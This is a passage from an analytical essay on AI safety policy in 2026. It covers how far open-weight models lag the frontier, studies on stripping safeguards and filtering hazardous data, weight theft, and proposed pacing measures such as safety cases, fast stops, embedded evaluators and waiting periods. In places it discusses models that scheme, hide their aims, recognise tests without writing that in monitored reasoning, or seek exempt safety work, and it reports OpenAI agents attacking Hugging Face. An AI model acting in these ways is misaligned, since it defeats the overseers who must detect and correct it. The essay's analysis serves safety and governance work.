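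Customers also test their products with a particular version of a model and dislike unexpected changes to it. If the company has promised to keep that version available for a year, a retrofit that is ready on the first day may not reach every customer until the year ends. The lead time should include that year, unless the contract lets the company replace an unsafe version immediately.

Customers who find access unreliable can move to models that nobody can withdraw. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* reports that the US government's unpredictable handling of Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol was pushing users towards Chinese open-weight models. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, customers used the top American and Chinese developers' models about equally in May. In June, use of the American models rose by two thirds and use of the Chinese ones tripled,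 which raised the Chinese share of the combined total to 64%. The suspension cannot explain all of that shift, because a strong Chinese model, GLM-5.2, came out the same month and Chinese models are much cheaper. But a regulator that often withdraws served models may move some of the risk to models it cannot control.

### The Safety Gap study

Releasing a model's weights removes most of the developer's options for adding assurance later. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards into four groups: limiting what a model can do, training it to refuse, controlling its inputs and outputs, and restricting who may use it. The last two require the developer to run the model, so a control argument is unavailable for an open-weight model. A trustworthiness argument covers only the model as published, because anyone can train it further. The developer can still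 make an inability argument, but it has to hold for the model after someone has removed its safeguards.

The study measured how much difference that removal makes. It covered two model families, Meta's Llama-3 and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, in sizes from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters. Dombrowski and colleagues tested each model with its safeguards intact and again without them, and calculated

effective dangerous capability = share of dangerous requests answered × accuracy on a test of related knowledge

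The safety gap is the difference between a model's results with and without its safeguards. Most models answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests with safeguards intact and up to 95% without them, while their knowledge was almost unchanged. Accuracy on the biology test rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama model to about 85% for the largest. If both answered 95% of requests, they would score 0.52 and 0.81 (accuracy multiplied by the share of requests answered). The largest model would score about 0.04 with its refusals intact.

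The gap grew with model size in both families, because larger models contained more knowledge and refusal training had only kept them from revealing it. A developer that tested only the intact models would have seen roughly the same low score at every size, except in one 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

Dombrowski and colleagues caution that two model families cannot establish a general pattern. The models also had only ordinary safeguards, not ones designed to survive tampering, although other researchers have found tamper-resistant safeguards fairly brittle. The score is a proxy because the knowledge questions are harmless, and a model might do worse on dangerous ones. The questions are also multiple choice with four options, so a model that knew nothing and answered every request would still score about 0.25. The growth with scale is more informative than any single score.

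### Keeping the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to produce models that really lacked hazardous knowledge. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data with text about hazardous biology removed. The strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list, which removed about 8% of the pre-training documents. A more careful version used a small classifier to readmit harmless documents in the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

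On questions that did not show the possible answers, the filtered models did about as well as chance, and their scores on general tests did not measurably drop. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach the knowledge back, the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after training could withstand. Training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge either. This matters because a business that adapts an open model for ordinary work can accidentally weaken its refusals.

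The experiments used small models that were weaker than others of their size, and they tested factual knowledge, which is only part of what an attacker needs. A filtered model could still use hazardous information that someone gave it, and no defence in the study withstood every attack. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not much for a determined adversary, though they suspect that good training material would be hard to obtain.

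The study is less useful for worst-case assurance about a model's aims. Other researchers found that filtering out toxic text did not reliably make models harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of the training documents, but not for tendencies. Scheming is a tendency, so a developer probably cannot filter it out. Filtering also has to happen before pre-training, so it cannot be applied to a model already released.

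O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a developer could keep hazardous knowledge in a separate database and open it only to trusted users. If that worked for a served model, the developer could later withdraw the dangerous ability without withdrawing the model.

### Open models a few months behind

Even a perfect retrofit at the leading companies would cover only their own models. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight model with the closed frontier on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, and found an average lag of four months. The lag grows to six months if catching up requires a strictly higher score than the closed model's, rather than one that is statistically hard to tell apart from it.

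Other estimates are similar. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports a lag of 4.4 months, which Mozilla, an advocate of open models, estimated by fitting METR's time horizons. For hacking, AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, lagged by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the hacking lag at six to seven months. Head Topics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* reports that a tracker by the engineer Sebastian Raschka, with data up to December 3, shows lags of mostly two to six months and the shortest figure of all, 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

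These figures may be too low. Epoch notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, and according to *How far behind are open models*, public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Companies also hold back some of their best models, so open models lag further behind the true frontier. On the other hand, The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that its tests may slightly underestimate open models, because nobody had tuned them for the evaluation.

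The time open-weight models take to catch up with leading companies' models sets a deadline for a retrofit. Suppose a leading company's model becomes dangerous in January, and worst-case assurance takes 24 months to develop. With a four-month lag, open-weight models reach the same level in May, and developers release them for 20 months before the method exists. With an eight-month lag, that period falls to 16 months. The difference matters more for a short programme, since a six-month one would finish two months too late with a four-month lag but two months early with an eight-month lag. Finishing early would help only if open-weight developers adopted the method and its effects survived users' later changes to the model.

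A company that serves a model itself can end the period of use without assurance by replacing the model with an assured one. If the company has published the model's weights, that period has no end date, which is presumably what AISI means when it calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible".

The Fable dispute illustrates this on a small scale. Anthropic found that other models could identify the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that published the parameters of K2.5 and K2.6. If Anthropic is right, the suspension removed an ability that attackers could get elsewhere, possibly from a copy beyond anyone's control.

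Developers and regulators have some room to act because many models are released in stages and the largest are hard to run. Many developers now offer a model on their own servers before they publish its parameters, and until then they can still change the model or cancel the release. According to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由*, the research firm RedMonk finds that the delay before publication is growing, though increasingly for commercial reasons instead of safety reviews. Among the largest open models, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's recommended setup uses at least 64 specialised chips. Most people would therefore use it through a cloud host, which could monitor them, but a government or a large criminal group could run its own copy.

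### Stolen parameters

Stealing a model's weights, like publishing them, creates copies that the developer can't later correct. A thief gets the frontier model itself, perhaps one the developer has never released, whereas published models tend to lag behind the frontier. Theft also has none of the public benefits of an open release, because outside researchers have no copy to examine and defenders may not know the stolen one exists.

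Keeping checkpoints for later audits creates a security risk, because each saved version is something else to steal. A retired model that the developer never assured could be more dangerous in a thief's hands than its assured successor. A company that keeps checkpoints for a future retrofit should protect them as carefully as the model it is selling, starting the day it creates them, because better security later will not recover a stolen copy.

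### What defenders gain from open models

Supporters of open release argue that more people can look for faults in a model they can download. In Anthropic's blind audit, access to the parameters seemed to help, but the successful teams also had the training data. Tom's Hardware reports that Mozilla counted 16 notable open releases, none of which included the full data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Outsiders who find a fault cannot repair the copies in circulation, but they can tell other developers what to avoid.

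An open model has already helped in an emergency. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, closed models' safeguards blocked Hugging Face's requests for help, according to @IT, so it used a GLM model instead. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* identifies the model as GLM-5.2 and reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic in the same article calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

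A later, assured model might also defend against earlier ones. Anthropic used a version of this approach when it gave Mythos 5 to selected defenders, who could look for flaws in their own software before attackers had an equally good tool. The approach works best when one fix protects against every attacker, as patching a software flaw does. It is weaker against biological weapons, because protecting people takes longer than patching software.

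The assured model also has to be capable enough. If a company stopped at one level for 24 months to develop its method, and open models started four months behind and kept doubling their time horizon every four months, their time horizon would be 32 times as long as the company's when it finished. That is probably too pessimistic, since some American companies accuse Chinese developers of training on the outputs of American models, and progress that depends on copying would slow if there were nothing new to copy. Defenders also keep their advantage only until attackers get a comparable model. If that takes four months, a hospital that needs six months to install a repair is exposed for two, even if the defending model finds every flaw on its first day.

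## Measures against switching too late

Developers cannot recall copies of a model that other people hold, so measures against switching too late have to work before release. OpenAI and Anthropic adopted or proposed several in the autumn of 2026. A measure can shorten one of the delays in the alarm formula, slow the growth of ability so that it doubles fewer times during those delays, or reduce the competitive pressure on companies to put off the switch.

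| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Safety documentation before a training run continues | OpenAI's guideline | The decision, which moves from release to the middle of training |
| Safety review before each stage of use | OpenAI's framework | The decision to let staff use a model |
| Automatic stops after an alert | OpenAI is introducing them | The time between an alert and action |
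| Outside evaluators inside the company | Begun at Anthropic, pledged by OpenAI | The time to notice, and rivals' doubts about one another |
| Risk assessment when training starts | Proposed law | The time to notice |
| A wait before a new model helps build the next | 14 days at Anthropic, 60 to 90 in a proposed law | The doubling time |
| Power to block models that outrun safety | Proposed law | Competition |
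| Common limits on capability | Proposed, with no figure | Competition |

None of these measures speeds up the research itself, which took up two thirds of the delay in the 24-month illustration. They can give researchers more time, or limit the harm until the research is done.

### Safety cases before training continues

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, argues that developers should have to produce at least structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that anyone can yet make such a case as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody designed.

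A review during training helps mainly because it happens before the model starts working inside the company. It also makes stopping the default, so the run continues only if someone has made the case for it.

According to ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, OpenAI wants several senior people, such as the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, to review the safety case, each with a veto. If each reviewer independently vetoed 50% of dangerous runs and 10% of safe ones, three reviewers would stop 87.5% of the dangerous runs, compared with 50% for one, but they would also stop 27% of the safe ones. Executives who share a deadline won't judge independently, so the real gain would be smaller. OpenAI also wants the performance reviews of managers responsible for a run to cover its safety case, which gives them a reason to start the work early.

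Several of the guidelines would make a later retrofit easier. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists keeping records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can overwrite. It also lists hiding a model's written reasoning from automated graders, so that training gives the model no incentive to make the reasoning look good. ITHome adds that a developer should be able to trace everything a misaligned model was used for, such as generating data or scoring other models, and undo the effects.

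OpenAI also wants developers to track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and to halt further training if the rate reaches a set limit. This addresses the central weakness of typical-case evidence. But developers detect test awareness largely by reading a model's written reasoning, so a model that recognised a test without writing that down could stay under the limit.

The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. A method like ARC's has to be running when pre-training begins, before reinforcement learning, so a review at the later stage would come too late for the company to use it. The documentation is also limited by the available evidence. A company can describe its sandboxes and monitors, which support a control argument, but it cannot yet show that the model has no hidden aims.

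### Faster stops

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026), OpenAI extended the idea to a model's whole life. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees and another before it reaches customers. During training, OpenAI keeps models off the live internet and relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. The company concedes that the new requirements slow its releases.

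As a model gains access to more systems, OpenAI plans to rely more on alignment and on controls built into the surrounding software. This is to be expected, since a contained model is of little use to staff or customers. But it means the company will rely most on alignment, for which it has only typical-case evidence, at the stage where a mistake does the most damage.

The clearest improvement is a faster response to alerts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes rules from August under which monitors should raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a concern. If the concern is a likely serious violation, the responsible teams should then pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI has since built a control that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command.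 Together, these limits add up to about an hour.

Under these rules, the staff who let the test continue despite the June alert, before the attack on Hugging Face, would have had to rule out a real problem first. That is better, although tired staff can still mistake a true alert for a false one. Under the September guidelines, a run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

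Responding to an alert within an hour instead of weeks helps a great deal in containing an attack, but it barely changes when research starts, because three weeks is only about a sixth of a doubling time. These rules also depend on an alert, and a model that hides its aims well may never trigger one.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place among a bank's staff. He wants them to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess training pipelines as well as finished models. Assessing pipelines matters here because several methods for worst-case assurance depend on choices the developer makes before the model is finished.

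Evaluators could help with two of the problems described earlier. They can tell outsiders about internal models, so that someone independent notices a crossed threshold sooner. They can also make it easier for rivals to keep a pact. In the repeated game, staying strict was worthwhile only if firms noticed cheating quickly, and an evaluator who sees internal training runs could cut the time needed to detect it from months to days.

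Amodei reported in November that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and he now wants the law to require them at every frontier company. thezvi praises the commitment but thinks it has not been fully carried out in practice, because companies are protecting trade secrets and giving evaluators less access than employees have. One result is that METR's assessment of Anthropic was heavily redacted.

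Amodei's outline for a law would also require a company to complete a risk assessment whenever it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, covering alignment, monitoring and security. This would address danger that arises before release. thezvi thinks a determined company could probably game any report a legislature specified. Anthropic already writes one safety framework to satisfy California's law, SB 53, and keeps another as its own policy. I think the objection is right about paperwork, but it is weaker when evaluators can compare the report with what they see inside the company, so there is reason to adopt the two measures together.

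### What a waiting period buys

The waiting period affects the doubling time. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, but Amodei wants a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary, reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which keeps a reactor's chain reaction from running away.

Researchers do not stop work during the wait, because they still have the previous model. If the new model would make them v times as fast as the old one, a wait of w days gets them as far as w/v days with the new model would have. The wait therefore costs

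w × (1 − 1/v) days

For v = 1.5, a 14-day wait delays the company by about 4.7 days with each new model, or 28 days over six models. A wait of 60 to 90 days delays it by 20 to 30 days per model, or four to six months over six models. The delay grows as models contribute more, and if v is very large, as it would be if the new model could do all the research alone, the company loses nearly the whole waiting period.

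Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects with the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and reached similar figures.

| Measure | Length in four-month doublings | Median delay in Lifland's model |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | 0.1 each time | 2 weeks to fully automated AI research, 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
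| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | 0.5 to 0.7 each time | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
| One six-week delay to pre-training | 0.3 | 2 to 3 days to dangerous abilities |

The six-week delay does so little because Anthropic's research continues during the wait, and the model it then trains will benefit from that research. Lifland thinks his model slightly understates this delay. All the medians come from wide distributions, and the figures for the longer wait rest on the generous assumption that it begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to an AI model. Amodei's version would cover only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company could avoid some waits by advancing in small steps.

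In the illustration, a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would raise the 24-month alarm from a time horizon of 20 minutes to between 36 and 47 minutes. The 14-day wait, which gains four weeks, would raise it to about 23 minutes. These gains are small compared with a two-year research programme.

The case for the wait is strongest if AI systems become able to build their own successors in days. A 60- to 90-day wait would then allow only four to six generations a year, giving people time to examine each one, while a 14-day wait would allow 26. Lifland also values the shorter wait as practice.

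The 14-day wait bars only one use of a model, and Anthropic exempts alignment, security and safety research. This could help by giving safety researchers the best model before capability researchers get it. But a scheming model would have good reason to want to do the exempt research. The company also has to separate safety research from capability research, and the two often share code and data.

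Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic alone draws that line, and that nobody outside the company saw the original November date for pre-training or will see when it starts. In October, the share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to protect the model's parameters from theft. This is some evidence that the delay is real, because false statements to investors carry legal risk. It also means the November 30 announcement was partly old news. Amodei says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

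### Common limits

A company that waits alone falls behind, so both companies also want limits that bind everyone. Amodei's proposal would let the government block the release, training or internal use of a model that presents an unacceptable risk to the public. It would stop companies from passing certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security. In the two-firm game, these limits are a penalty on both firms.

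OpenAI's version began with its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. On September 6 he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports. In November, in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, he proposed a way to measure when companies should stop. A language model predicts each token of a text from the tokens before it. Its log-perplexity is

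−(1/N) × sum over the N tokens of ln(probability the model gave to the actual token)

and a lower value means better predictions. On OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model that produced groundbreaking mathematics about 0.76. If the logarithms are natural ones, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, or about 50%, and does not know what they will be.

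He wants developers to agree on a limit that none will cross until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring their models, such as a successor to today's monitoring of written reasoning. He also wants shared norms for red-teaming the safety cases of new models by the time anyone first uses them. He expects current alignment audits to get worse and models to recognise tests more often, which means typical-case evidence is running out.

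A developer can measure perplexity as soon as pre-training ends, and unlike the results of ability tests, the score does not depend on the testers' skill at drawing out the model's abilities. But it does not show which abilities the model has. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Within that period, METR's time horizon doubled about six times between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and a limit based only on perplexity would have reflected almost none of that increase.

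Pachocki acknowledges that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and proposes using it with other measures. He also notes that companies use different data, and that as scores approach an unknown floor, smaller improvements will mean larger jumps in ability. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief has similar doubts about comparing companies' scores, and that Google DeepMind researchers note that a low score does not prove accuracy.

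OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, adopted the idea on November 30. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far AI can exceed human intelligence, even if it is perfectly aligned, and safeguards that a developer must demonstrate before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to test whether people can monitor the model. This is a requirement for control, and control can hold only while the model cannot outwit its monitors.

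do Rosario (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*, notes that Pachocki gave no value for the first limit and no date. Business Standard finds no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help to train its successor, and no plan for enforcing limits across borders. A September statement on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) had urged AI companies to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify. Some such agreements would be legally difficult for competitors to make, which is one reason Amodei wants government support.

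### Critics who want years instead of weeks

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait almost too small to discuss. He assumes six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and no progress during each wait, and he considers both assumptions generous. They give 84 days of extra time, though by the calculation above it would be nearer 28. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should delay or abandon the project unconditionally, whereas Amodei will adopt the longer wait only if his competitors do.

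Lifland supports the risk assessments, the tests, the evaluators and the wait, but he thinks they fall far short. He thinks making the risk very small takes many years of slowdown. He does not believe that companies are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI doing much of the research. The American lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown he thinks is needed, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate one. He would resume research only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

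Amodei rejects a complete halt and hopes for an extra year or two, but his proposal would gain less than one year. With the six models and 1.5-fold gains assumed above, gaining a year would require a wait of about six months per model, twice the longest period he suggests as a starting point. The rest would have to come from the agency using its power to lengthen the wait, or from a strict limit on capability.

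The disagreement is mostly about R, the research time. If existing methods need only careful work on models like today's, a year or two might be enough. But ARC's slow progress from random networks to trained ones and the open problems in debate suggest that anything deserving to be called worst-case assurance would take longer. On this point I find Lifland more convincing.

Lifland also disagrees about how to limit capability. A rule that blocks models unless safety has improved to match needs someone to judge whether it has improved enough, and he thinks contested judgments are unavoidable because so little is known about assessing these risks. He prefers caps on the computing that companies use for AI research, which an inspector could measure without judging safety. But a METR employee quoted by thezvi says much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing more efficiently.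 If so, a fixed cap would allow more progress each year unless the regulator kept lowering it.

### Critics who fear capture and lost ground

Other critics think the proposals go too far. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that Amodei writes for pages about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who could switch it off. According to Freedom Bunker, he also expects leading companies, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and shut out competitors. China's Global Times made a similar complaint about the September essay, accusing America of wanting "regulatory monopolies" that shut China out (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

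The risk of regulatory capture differs between the measures. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier slows the leaders and leaves followers free to catch up, so it does little to protect the companies that proposed it. Audits, evaluators and safety cases have fixed costs that burden small firms more, and whoever defines "frontier" decides which firms pay them. Amodei's other positions are somewhat at odds with the
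 charge of capture. Industries that have captured their regulators usually ask for a federal law that broadly stops states from regulating further, and for compliance to protect them from lawsuits. Amodei opposes such a law and does not want compliance to give companies that protection.

The fear of losing ground is better supported. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, while Anthropic postponed its next training run. Altman and Brockman complain that they make safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. The governments that could impose a common rule were reluctant. Alberto reports that President Trump responded to the September essay that "whoever wins AI wins".

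AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests starting with rules inside the United States, although the group's earlier plan put international agreement first. A domestic rule solves the problem between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But it does not bind Chinese developers, so it can hold the American companies back only for a limited time before it has to be relaxed or extended abroad.

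### The cost of switching too early

A company or government can also demand worst-case assurance too soon. The harm depends on whether it demands research or results. Starting a small research group years early costs salaries and some computing. Forbidding further training until someone produces a worst-case argument would give up all the benefits new models would have brought in the meantime, and at present it would amount to a ban with no end date.

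Those losses include lives. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Suppose a year's delay loses one year of such benefits and a catastrophe would lose a hundred. The delay is then worth it if it cuts the chance of catastrophe by more than one percentage point. If models are still too weak for researchers to learn much from them, a year's delay may cut the risk by only a tenth of a point, and so do more harm than good. Someone who thinks a catastrophe would lose ten thousand years of benefits, because it would end the human future, would easily accept the same delay.

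A premature rule can also demand the wrong thing. Karnofsky (2024) argued in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that early regulation, or even early pressure to follow voluntary standards, could be badly designed and obstruct progress. He also thought that moving too slowly could mean tolerating high risk, and that mature knowledge of these risks could take decades to develop. A regulator that had required maps of a model's internals in 2023 would have mandated methods that later failed on real models.

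Demanding a worst-case argument may be hardest on honest companies. If no one can supply one, a company can stop, say openly that it does not have one, or present its test results as if they were one. A regulator that accepts test results as a worst-case argument makes matters worse than before, because a document now certifies the model as safe. OpenAI avoids this pretence by describing safety cases as something it is building towards, but this leaves it without a standard that a run can clearly fail.

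Karnofsky proposes that companies publish rough commitments early, try them, and revise them often. Critics should then focus more on whether a company keeps resolving its open questions than on whether each version is rigorous. But a revision can remove the binding part, as happened when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Revision is safer if someone outside the company has to agree that the evidence justifies the change.

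The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes commitments that postpone most of the burden on developers. If a model has a specified dangerous ability, the developer must have specified protections in place or delay the model. People who disagree about whether the danger is near can still agree to this. But if the commitment takes effect only when a model reaches the dangerous level, research on the protections starts too late, unless the developer has already worked back from that level to the date when research must begin.

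A company could therefore attach different duties to different levels. At a 20-minute time horizon, it would have to fund the research and keep the training records, which costs little if the danger turns out to be far off. It would not have to produce the worst-case argument or stop until it neared the dangerous level. Governments can also prepare early. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on regulating transformative AI, warns that the institutions needed to govern it well take a long time to build, so waiting until the uncertainty clears may leave too little time. An agency could hire evaluators and obtain the legal power to lengthen a waiting period years before it has reason to use that power.
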